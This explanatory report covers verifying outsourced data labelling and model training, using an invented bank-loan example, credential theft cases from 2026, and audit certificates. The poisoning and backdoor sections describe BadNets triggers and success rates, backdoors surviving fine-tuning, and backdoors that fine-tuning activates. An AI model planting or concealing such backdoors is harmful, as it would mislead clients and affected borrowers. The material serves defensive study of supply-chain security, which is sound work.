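# Verifying outside providers of data preparation and model training

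## What is outsourced and what a client needs to check

Machine learning builds software from examples. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. Many organisations that want a model do only part of this work themselves. They buy data from one firm, labels from another and often the training too, and then rely on a model they did not see being made. The organisation that commissions the work is the client, the firms it pays are providers, and the people or automated agents who do the work inside a provider are its operators.

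Buyers of ordinary software have a milder version of the same problem, because an engineer can read source code, whereas nobody can work out from a large model's weights what it will do with every input. The client therefore has to rely on evidence about how the provider made the model and on tests of how the model behaves.

### From raw data to a delivered model

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, divide a model's life into data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. Providers sell work at every stage.

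Data processing starts with collection. Chinese model developers buy records of how people use software, and *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of work. The American firm Micro1 pays people to film themselves handling objects at home to train robots. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 can sell some of its data to several customers at once, so a fault in one dataset may end up in several companies' models.

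The next outsourced task is labelling, in which a person, or increasingly a program, attaches the right answer to each record. In preference rating, a related task, raters grade or compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates now do this on contract, as Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Mercor, one of the firms that hire them, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that came from companies that build general-purpose models, but Mercor's fundraising documents also list the bank Citi as a customer.

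Most clients who outsource training buy fine-tuning. The provider takes a base model already trained on a large general dataset and trains it further on the client's smaller, specialised one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone. Those customers upload data and choose settings, but OpenAI keeps the weights, so they can use the resulting model only over the internet. Training a model from scratch with outside help is rarer and much more expensive. The financial company Revolut did it with the chipmaker Nvidia, using 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to an Nvidia director in The Paypers' *Fintech, AI, and open source*.

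Clients also outsource some of the checking. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that all three companies used the same outside firm for the security tests behind a run of incidents in 2026. Certification is similar. An auditor inspects a provider and states that it meets some standard, so a client who relies on that statement depends on the auditor as well as the provider.

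### A bank and its two providers

For example, a bank with 100,000 old business-loan files might want a model that reads a new application and marks it "sound" or "doubtful" for a credit officer. The bank pays firm A to read and label the old files. It pays firm B to fine-tune a base model on the labelled files for three epochs (full passes over the data). The finished model outputs one of the two labels and no other text. The bank's own officers label another 2,000 files, which neither firm sees, and the bank will accept the model if it gets 95% of those right.

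The example is invented, but lenders do work this way. Software may score and rate a corporate borrower before a banker speaks to it, according to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes banks that buy "data, parameter values, or complete models" and may never receive the underlying code, data or methodology. That guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, but it covers a plain classifier like the bank's. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a bank that hires a third party is as responsible for the activity as if it had done the work in-house.

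### Four kinds of provider, one bad model

Suppose the delivered model's only fault is that it marks nearly every file with one loan broker's distinctive cover sheet as sound, whatever the accounts inside look like. Of the bank's 2,000 test files, 20 came through this broker, and 8 of those are doubtful. If the model gets all 8 wrong, its score drops by 0.4 of a percentage point, and the bank still accepts the model.

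Carelessness would be enough to produce this model. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client cut the time allowed for each task and who went unpaid for work that ran over. A labeller at firm A working on those terms might glance at a tidy cover sheet, tick "sound" and move on. If this happened often enough, the model would learn from the training examples that a tidy cover sheet means a good loan. Nobody would have intended this, and some of the blame would lie with whoever set the time limit.

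A cost-cutting provider knowingly delivers less than it bills for. Jin and colleagues describe a client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 samples and gets one epoch over 50,000. This takes a sixth of the computation, and the resulting model may still pass rough checks. If the half that firm B leaves out happens to contain most of the broker's failed loans, the model gets very little training on the evidence against the cover sheet. Firm A can also cut costs, for example by having a cheap program guess the labels and billing for expert readers. 虎嗅网 relays claims that some suppliers have sold synthetic data with an expert's endorsement.

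A malicious provider causes faults deliberately. The broker might bribe someone at firm A to mark its bad loans as sound, or someone at firm B to add forged files to the training set. Jin and colleagues describe an employee who adds forged examples and removes them after training, which would leave a clean dataset on firm B's disks. Insiders do interfere with training. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for it.

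Finally, even if both firms are honest and competent, an outsider with a stolen password could change the broker's labels while the files are in firm A's storage. Firm A's systems would treat the intruder as staff. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes a similar attack in 2026, in which the attacker used the provider's valid credentials and Uber's alerts never fired.

The bank can't tell these cases apart by looking at the model, but they call for different evidence. A careless firm will hand over truthful records that include its mistakes. A cost-cutting firm will fake the records if that is cheaper than doing the work, so a check that makes faking cost more than the work may be all the bank needs. A malicious firm may spend more on deception than the job was worth. A firm that has suffered a break-in will sincerely vouch for a file that someone else has altered.

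### Poisoning, backdoors and BadNets

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The bribed labeller who marks bad loans as sound is poisoning the bank's data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as the cover sheet that makes a doubtful file pass as sound. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but a trainer who controls the weights can also create one by setting them by hand.

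*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to state clearly what this means for outsourced training. In its set-up, a user sends a trainer the network design and the training data, and the trainer sends back weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she measures the accuracy of the weights on validation data that the trainer has never seen, and accepts them only if the accuracy reaches a threshold *a\**. The bank's 95% test is the same rule. A malicious trainer then needs weights that score at least *a\** on the validation data and give wrong answers on inputs with the trigger. These two requirements barely conflict, because if no validation example contains the trigger, the test does not limit what the network does when the trigger appears.

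The researchers tried this on a network that finds and classifies American road signs. They added copies of training images with a small sticker drawn on the sign, labelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the mixture. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. A sticker with a picture of a bomb caused the same error on 94.2% of stickered stop signs but lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points, which a strict threshold might have caught. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

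These were small image networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern language models. The gap in the acceptance test, however, still exists for those models. Scanners that look for malicious code often miss a backdoor because the attack changes the model's behaviour and need not add any code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) still lists this difficulty among the supply-chain risks of language models. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no feasible test of a model's answers can find.

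### Four questions

What the bank wants to know comes down to four questions:

- Who had access to the data, the code and the weights?
- Are the data right?
- Did the provider run the agreed training?
- Does the model contain hidden behaviour?

A good answer to one of these questions usually gives little reassurance about the others. For example, a complete access log for the label files would include the bribed employee, who was authorized to open them. The log would help the bank narrow its search once it suspected something, but the bank couldn't use it to tell whether a given label is correct.

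Even if the bank rereads every label and finds them all correct, firm B can still train on only half of them or start from a weaker base model than the one in the contract. If an intruder has altered the labels, firm B can do exactly what it promised and still produce a bad model. A flawless proof of the computation would then show only that firm B had trained the model as promised.

Correct data and an honest training run are still not enough, as an experiment in *BadNets* shows. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network built for American road signs and adapted it to Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might, by retraining the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The adapted network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean one. When the trigger was present, it scored 61.6%, while the clean network scored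 70.2%. The backdoor had survived, though in a much weaker form. The attackers could strengthen it by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, but this somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary signs. The bank may therefore receive a faulty model even if firm A and firm B both do their jobs properly, because the fault can come from the base model. Testing the base model first might not help either, since *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that fine-tuning itself activates.

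A model with no hidden behaviour may still have received only a sixth of the training the bank paid for. It would then do worse on unusual loans, and the bank would have no record of why.

### Fingerprints, signatures and two kinds of assurance

Some of these questions are easier to answer once the parties can confirm that they are talking about the same file. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, so altering one of the 100,000 labels gives the label file a different hash. This helps only if somebody compares the hashes, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed but not why. Gu and colleagues found a model in a popular online collection whose published hash did not match the file on offer. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments from users, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues thought the model's author had most likely updated the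 file and forgotten to update the hash.

A commitment is a file's fingerprint, or hash, which someone publishes in advance so that they cannot swap the file later without detection. If firm A gives the bank the hash of the label file on the day it finishes, the bank can check whether anyone has replaced the file before training. Jin and colleagues ask the training provider to commit to its base model before it signs any contract, when it doesn't yet know which client it might want to attack.

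A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. Firm A uses the key to compute the signature from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If firm A signs the label file, it can't plausibly deny later that it delivered those labels, unless someone has stolen the key. The signature does not make the labels correct. Model publishers often describe how they made a model, but Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that users have to take the description at face value. A publisher can falsify a signed description just as easily, but the client knows whose key was used to sign it.

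A certificate is an auditor's statement that a firm met a standard. Firm B might show the bank a certificate that it restricts access to customers' data and reviews its staff's permissions. The Federal Reserve suggests that banks may review such reports when they choose a provider, and consider whether a report's scope fits the activity they are buying. Firm B's certificate would probably not cover whether it trained a model for three epochs or one.

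An attestation here is evidence, signed by a key held in hardware, of which code ran on which inputs. For the bank, it might record the hashes of a training program, the label file it ran on and the weights it produced. An attestation covers a single job and depends on trust in the chip maker, whereas a certificate depends on trust in the auditor. For checking the epochs, an attestation is much better evidence. But if firm A's labellers read only the cover sheet of each file, the attestation will contain the correct hash of a label file full of errors. An auditor who had asked how long the labellers spent on each file would have been more useful to the bank.

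## Contractor credentials and the access they give

Firm A's labellers need to open the bank's loan files, and firm B's training program needs to read the labels. Both get access with a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer checks before letting its holder into a system. People usually type a password, while programs usually send an API key, a long random string, with each request. The receiving system looks up the key to find what its holder may do.

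A valid credential proves only that its holder has the secret, not who they are, how they got it or what they intend to do with it. The bank's storage system therefore cannot distinguish a labeller at firm A from a cousin who borrowed her password or a thief on another continent. It also cannot detect a bribed labeller, who uses her own account.

Many systems ask for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. This makes a stolen password less useful, but after login the system typically gives the browser a session token, and for the next few hours the token alone grants access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal group that ran a fake sign-up portal and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active token, which the group could use to get around both the password and the second proof.

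### From identity check to revocation

The provider should check who will hold a credential before anyone creates it. For a person, this might mean checking a passport and holding a video interview. For a program, it might mean recording which machine runs it and why. If a firm hires an impostor, the impostor will hold a genuine credential even if every later step is done correctly.

Issuing a credential means creating a secret and getting it to its holder, ideally without leaving a copy in an email thread. Each holder should have their own. If forty labellers share one login, firm A can see from the access log that somebody changed a label but not who, and it can't remove one labeller's access without locking out the other thirty-nine.

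The scope of a credential is the set of things it allows, such as reading one folder or changing any file in the account. An overly broad scope can make a small theft much worse. In 2026 an attacker apparently used a token stolen from Context.ai, which makes AI office software, to enter the Google Workspace of the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but according to The Hacker News (2026), at least one Vercel employee seems to have signed up with a work account and granted the software "Allow All" permissions.

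Some credentials expire on a set date. Rotation means replacing a working credential with a new one, either on a schedule or after a suspected leak. Revocation means making the system that issued a credential stop accepting it. Deleting a key from a provider's platform does not revoke it, because the platform holds only a copy. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the AI provider Fireworks AI warned its customers about this after a break-in.

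The same article describes how the security firm Wiz tracked AI keys stolen from two companies. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single request from a home internet address within 30 minutes of the theft, along with keys from other organisations. One key then received 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone used it for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. A week after the theft, someone used the other key for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Revoking both keys on the first day would have prevented nearly all of this, but each company would have had to notice one tiny request.

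The thieves in these cases wanted free use of expensive models, which they could resell. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. One resale service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, according to Help Net Security. Because stolen keys are easy to sell, thieves may break into a provider even if they have no interest in its clients.

### Limiting what a thief can do

Least privilege means giving each credential only the access its task requires. This limits what a thief can reach with a stolen credential, though it can't protect the data the task requires. It also has to cover the power to change permissions. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case in which an attacker held a long-lived key to a cloud account that at first had no access to AI models. The attacker obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests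 in two minutes.

Short-lived tokens expire after minutes or hours, and the holder must prove its identity again to get a new one. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. In the Wiz cases, a one-hour token would have worked when the thief first tested it but expired before the bulk use. The delay between theft and use can be even longer. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes tokens stolen in May 2026 that attackers reused weeks later. But short-lived tokens give little protection if the thief also has the long-lived secret that a program uses to get new ones.

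Workload identity removes the need for that long-lived secret. Instead, the platform that runs a program, or workload, certifies the program's identity. When firm B's training job starts, the platform gives it a signed statement identifying it as, for example, job 12 of the loan project. The bank's storage system checks the platform's signature, looks up what job 12 may read and issues a token that lasts an hour. The job's settings file contains no key for a thief to copy. However, an intruder who can run programs on the platform may get the same statement, because the platform issues it to any program running under that job's name.

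With network restriction, a system accepts a credential only from listed internet addresses. Trend Micro describes a theft in which attackers tried to use a token belonging to Okta, a login software company. The attempt failed immediately because Okta had restricted the token to its own list of trusted addresses. Network restriction limits the use of a stolen credential from the thief's own machines, but it does not stop a thief already inside the provider's network from sending requests from an approved address.

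### The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026

Fireworks AI runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On October 6, the company discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* says they belonged to an employee, but Fireworks has described them only as internal. As David notes, it has not explained how the outsider got them.

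The intruder read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts. These are settings that a program reads when it starts, and customers had stored keys and tokens in them. Fireworks first reported that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. By November 9 it had found that the damage extended to "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to an update quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A client who asked in early October whether its training data were safe might therefore have received a sincere but wrong answer.

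A second incident began on October 23 at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an attacker reached the machines through that company's systems and ran a program on them, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks said it detected this the same day. Bloomberg's sources put the loss at tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. Workload identity might not have helped here, because the attacker was running programs on Fireworks' own machines. Fireworks' clients also depended on a company they had not hired and may never have heard of.

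Cybernews reports that Fireworks' repairs included replacing credentials, removing unnecessary elevated privileges and making it harder to create unauthorized credentials. The removal of privileges suggests that some accounts had more access than they needed, though it does not show that the attacker used those accounts.

#### Uber

Uber had taken several of the usual precautions. According to its filing with Iowa's attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber had built a separate cloud storage environment for the provider's work. Uber's own security team oversaw it and had turned on alerts. On October 7 an attacker used the provider's credentials to get in and took images of driving licences, along with the names, addresses, birth dates and licence numbers extracted from them. No alert fired because the attacker used "valid credentials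 and data flows enabled by the compromise" at the provider.

Uber notified 149,346 people, according to a filing in Oregon reported by Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed to ITPro that the provider was Fireworks.

The separate environment limited the damage because the stolen credentials opened none of Uber's other systems, but it held a great many licences. Uber could have reduced the loss by deleting each image soon after the provider processed it, if the work allowed that. Network restrictions might not have helped, because the mention of data flows suggests that the requests came through the provider's own systems. An alert for unusual volume could have worked if the attacker copied files much faster than the provider normally read them.

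A faster warning to Uber might have helped most. Fireworks discovered the misuse on October 6, and the attacker read Uber's data on October 7. Uber heard about the misuse on October 9 and cut the connection. If Uber had known on October 6, it might have prevented the theft.

#### Cursor

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a cloud storage bucket. The bucket held traces, which are records of users' sessions with coding agents. The traces were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor could use their data for training. According to Cursor's account in Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, an attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the traces.

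Some traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter business software that Cursor relied on and found more credentials there, including some that users had sent to customer support. Cursor noticed the activity and revoked the Fireworks key, but the attacker already had a credential that could publish to Cursor's extension marketplace, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* explains. On October 29 the attacker used it to publish a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding extension.

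The tampered copy of the Claude Code extension stayed up for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to give the attacker remote access to their machines. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* adds that a key step required administrator rights, so it would have failed on most of those machines.

The key was read-only, but it still led to tampering because the files it opened contained other keys. Training data made from chats, emails or code can easily contain passwords. If Cursor had scanned the traces and removed the secrets before sharing them, the attacker could not have taken the next step. Short-lived tokens would probably have had the same effect, since most of the tokens in a 2025 trace would have expired long before October 2026. Restricting the bucket to Fireworks' network could have prevented even the first copy if the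 attacker was working from outside that network.

#### Notion

Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to classify its customers' conversations with its AI assistant. On November 2, Fireworks told Notion that attackers had reached a small set of its data, which at first appeared to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had there. Six days after the first warning, Fireworks confirmed that the attackers had real transcripts. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected.

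Notion said that Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep its data, but did not explain in its notice why the transcripts were in storage. Notion could have reduced the damage by sending fewer transcripts or by checking that Fireworks deleted them. Better control of Notion's keys would not have helped once Fireworks had stored a copy. Notion also found working keys to its own service in the stolen messages and revoked them on November 11.

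#### The links between the incidents

Uber, Notion and Cursor each trace their loss to Fireworks. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, had described Cursor's link to Fireworks on a podcast as preliminary information, and Cursor confirmed it on November 13, according to Inc. Russia. David points out that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

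The break-ins at Fireworks were part of a larger wave. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, but found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame one group for all the incidents. Fireworks attributes its own breaches to criminals who sell access to models. The companies report stolen datasets and model weights but do not mention altered ones. A client with files on an affected platform could check whether they were altered if it had kept a hash of each file from before the break-in.

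### LiteLLM, Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. It tends to run on machines that hold access keys for all those companies' models. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP stole the project's publishing credential and released a tampered version. The project's maintainers traced the theft to Trivy, a security scanner they ran in their automated build. TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy.

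The tampered version of LiteLLM collected passwords and keys from computers that installed it. ISA Cybersecurity's *Five Lessons Learned from the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes a 40-minute window and 153 gigabytes of stolen data, including cloud keys, environment variables and keys to AI providers. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) reports that the security firm CloudSEK estimated the attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. The number that lost anything may be much smaller. LiteLLM held security certificates at the time, though critics have disputed their value.

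The labelling firm Mercor confirmed that it was one of the victims. Researchers also linked its breach to the tampered library, according to Kiteworks' *Supply Chain Breaches*. Hackers using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. Wired reported in April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. Meta had reason to worry even if none of its own systems were affected, because a labelling firm's instructions and examples can reveal what a client is training its next model to do.

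Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorized users had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. One member of the group reportedly had access to Anthropic's systems through work for a contractor. The group then guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming pattern, which it knew partly from the Mercor leak. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. Mercor confirmed the link to LiteLLM, but the claim that its leaked data helped the group rests on Bloomberg's reporting.

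Different controls apply at each point in this chain. Companies that had set their computers to install only a version of LiteLLM with a known hash would not have installed the tampered one. For companies that did, short-lived tokens would have made much of the stolen material useless within a day. Workload identity could have removed the LiteLLM project's need to store a publishing credential, although a compromised scanner inside the publishing job might still have been able to request one. Mercor could have reduced its loss by ensuring that the keys on any machine running LiteLLM gave access to very little else.

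Credential rotation and expiry would have made little difference in the Mythos case as Bloomberg describes it, because the contractor's credential was genuine and current. Anthropic or its vendor needed a system that checked whether that account was allowed to use that model. Such a check would have kept the group out even if they knew the model's address.

### Scale AI's public documents

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, another large labelling provider, kept project documents for clients including Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could read them, and edit some of them, without needing a stolen credential. Some documents contained instructions marked confidential, and others listed workers' private email addresses. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

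Rotating, expiring or revoking credentials would not have protected Scale's exposed documents, because no credential was needed to open them. A company-wide setting that required a login for every document would have stopped the exposure at almost no cost and given Scale a record of who opened each file. Because some documents were editable, a stranger could also have changed one line of a labelling guide and altered thousands of labels, all entered by honest workers with valid logins.

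### The bank's keys

Firms A and B need at least the following credentials to do the work for the bank.

| Credential | Holder | Purpose | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read key to the loan files | Firm A | Load files into the labelling tool | Copy all 100,000 files |
| Personal login | Each labeller | Read and label a batch of files | Copy that batch and change its labels |
| Write key to the label store | Firm A | Deliver the finished labels | Replace labels before training |
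| Signing key | Firm A | Sign the label file | Make replaced labels look genuine |
| Read key to the files and labels | Firm B | Load the training data | Copy the dataset and any passwords in it |
| Job credential | Firm B | Start training on rented processors | Change the training program or run other programs at firm B's expense |
| Write key to the model store | Firm B | Save the model during and after training | Swap the base model or the finished one |
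| Upload key | Firm B | Deliver the model to the bank | Submit a different model |

A thief with one of the read keys can embarrass the bank and harm its borrowers, but a thief with a write key can also change the model. The crooked loan broker could therefore gain about as much from the write key to the label store as from a bribe. Firm A should keep its signing key on a different machine from that write key, so that a thief who steals only one can't pass off new labels as firm A's. Both of firm A's storage keys should expire on the day it delivers the labels. Firm B's upload key should only allow uploads to a holding area, where the bank tests the model before any credit officer uses it.

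Neither firm should have a key that opens the bank's 2,000 test files. If the bank keeps the test files in the same folder as the training files, firm B's read key will open both. Firm B could then cut costs by training on the test files, and pass the 95% threshold with a model that does much worse on new applications.

The bribed labeller is harder to deal with, because she uses her own login, from the right office, on files that firm A gave her. Restricting her access to those files still limits how much she can change. If the broker's share of the training files matches its share of the test files, about 1,000 of the 100,000 came through it. If firm A assigns files at random among forty labellers, she will see only about 25 of the broker's files, and some of those will be sound loans anyway. If her colleagues label the rest correctly, her false labels are probably too few to teach the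 model that the cover sheet means a good loan. The broker would have to bribe many more labellers or find someone with the write key.

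## Audit certificates and continuous monitoring of contractors

The bank can require firm B to use short-lived tokens and separate logins, but it usually can't inspect firm B's systems to check that it does. Most clients ask for an auditor's certificate instead. SOC 2 reports follow the rules of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a similar standard for managing AI systems.

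All of them deal with controls, which are specific measures such as closing a leaver's account within a day.

| Certificate | What the auditor states | Period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The firm described its system fairly and designed suitable controls | A single date | The firm's description, documents and settings |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, and the controls worked | Usually 3 to 12 months, already past | The same, plus samples of records from the period |
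| ISO 27001 | The firm's system for managing information security meets the standard | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits | Documents, interviews and samples of records |
| ISO 42001 | The firm's system for managing AI meets the standard | Three years, with yearly follow-up audits | Documents, interviews and samples of records |

In all four cases the firm under audit normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies most of the evidence.

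Every SOC 2 audit covers security. The audited firm decides whether to add other categories, such as privacy or processing integrity (whether a system does its work completely and accurately). An ISO 42001 auditor checks, among other things, that the firm has a process for managing the quality of its training data, but doesn't certify any particular dataset or model.

### From "certified" to "safe for this job"

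Suppose firm B shows the bank a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report covering January to June, but the bank's training job will run in November. To conclude that the job is safe with firm B, the bank has to make several further assumptions.

Anyone who relies on an audit certificate has to assume that an independent auditor really did the tests, because a report with conclusions copied from a template could look just like a real one.

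The bank also has to assume that the audit covered the machines that will train its model. Firm B may have included only its main platform in the audit and then rented processors elsewhere for the bank's job. SOC 2 lets a firm leave a subcontractor's controls out of the audit if the report discloses this. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises clients to check whether the services they depend on are in scope, when the testing took place and what has changed since. By November, firm B could have a new security team and a new cloud host. Firms often cover such a gap with their own unaudited letter stating that nothing important has changed.

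Auditors usually test samples. If 300 people left firm B during the period and the firm forgot to close 15 of their accounts, an auditor who checked 25 leavers at random would have about a 26% chance of missing all 15.

Even a perfect audit may not cover what matters to the bank, such as the number of epochs. A control can also work as designed without preventing the harm. For example, the bribed labeller has permission to open her files, and Uber's alerts did not go off because the thief's credentials were valid.

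That makes six assumptions: the tests were real, the scope was right, nothing important has changed since June, the sample was representative, the controls are relevant, and the controls are strong enough to stop an attacker. If the bank gives each a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 53%.

A genuine certificate is still useful because it means that at least once a year an outsider asked firm B for proof that it closes old accounts. A Type 2 report covers specific controls over a limited period. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security adviser Jeff Brown says that such a report was never meant to guarantee security.

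### The Delve affair

Delve is an American startup whose software helps companies prepare for audits. In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one of its clients accused it of inventing evidence and writing conclusions that only an auditor may write (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). According to the employee, outside audit firms then signed the reports without doing real tests.

The evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to its clients' audit reports. DeepDelver and several colleagues compared the text of 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts, and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them and the same ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492. All 259 Type 2 reports had the same test results. In each one, the auditor supposedly could not test the control for security incidents because none had occurred, and the sentence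 stating this was missing the same word. According to the reports, none of the 259 companies had lost a customer or made a significant change to its key staff.

If each company has a 90% chance of losing no customers in a three-month audit period, the chance that all 259 companies lose none is 0.9 to the power of 259, or about one in 700 billion. Whoever wrote that sentence almost certainly did not check each company, but the calculation doesn't establish that the auditors left the sentence in the final versions.

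Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve gives customers a draft report to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve also says that its pre-filled board minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct, and that similar wording is normal when many companies adopt the same controls. According to TechInformed, Delve published the response on March 20 and offered customers free repeat audits four days later.

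Delve and DeepDelver agree that a leak happened and that Delve supplied draft reports, but they disagree about what the auditors did next. The matching text is the strongest part of the accusation because anyone with the leaked files can check it. The claim that Delve's leaders knowingly committed fraud depends much more on DeepDelver's interpretation. Some drafts contained test results before the client had described its own systems. That is hard to explain as ordinary standardisation, but an honest auditor could still have replaced those results later.

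The AICPA has since said that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures do not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), which doesn't name Delve. Auditors should therefore fit their tests to each company's risks, even when two companies have the same controls. The AICPA told the accountants who review audit firms that one SOC 2 file is often too few to reveal this problem, and suggested comparing about five. Enrolled firms have a review every three years, and each review covers one year of work, according to the *Peer Review Annual Report 2025*. An audit firm could therefore issue template reports for a long time before a reviewer examined one.

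DeepDelver's account also reflects badly on Delve's clients. The author's company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and said nothing when Delve's software gave false answers to a customer's security questionnaire. Some of its large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test (a simulated attack) that the company claimed to have had, and it couldn't produce one. A client like the bank could likewise pick five of firm B's controls at random and ask for the records behind them.

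#### LiteLLM and Mercor

Attackers compromised LiteLLM's software library in March 2026. The company had used Delve for two security certifications, according to DigitalToday. After the attack, its chief technology officer said it would recertify through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and choose its own auditor. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the recertification would cover SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. LiteLLM later published a new SOC 2 Type 2 report and said in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated it.

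There is little evidence that a bad certificate caused the attack. An honest auditor might have asked how the company protected the publishing credential that the attackers stole, or might instead have tested the accounts of 25 people who had left and found them all closed. The new report is better evidence than the old one because LiteLLM chose the auditor itself, but both reports cover a past period.

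Mercor lost data in the LiteLLM attack, but it was not a Delve customer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a lawsuit that nevertheless calls Delve one of Mercor's vendors. If Mercor relied on Delve's work, it did so only through LiteLLM's certificates.

### What law and official guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on the organisation that develops it, or has it developed and uses it under its own name. The Act calls this organisation the provider, which for the loan model would be the bank rather than its contractors. Article 10 requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. Under Article 25, the bank would need a written agreement with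 each supplier of components or services for the system, setting out the information, technical access and help that the bank needs to comply. An ISO 42001 certificate does not replace these requirements.

The Act classifies systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. A model that scores only companies would probably fall outside that category, but one that also scores sole traders might not. These rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and Council both backed delaying them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

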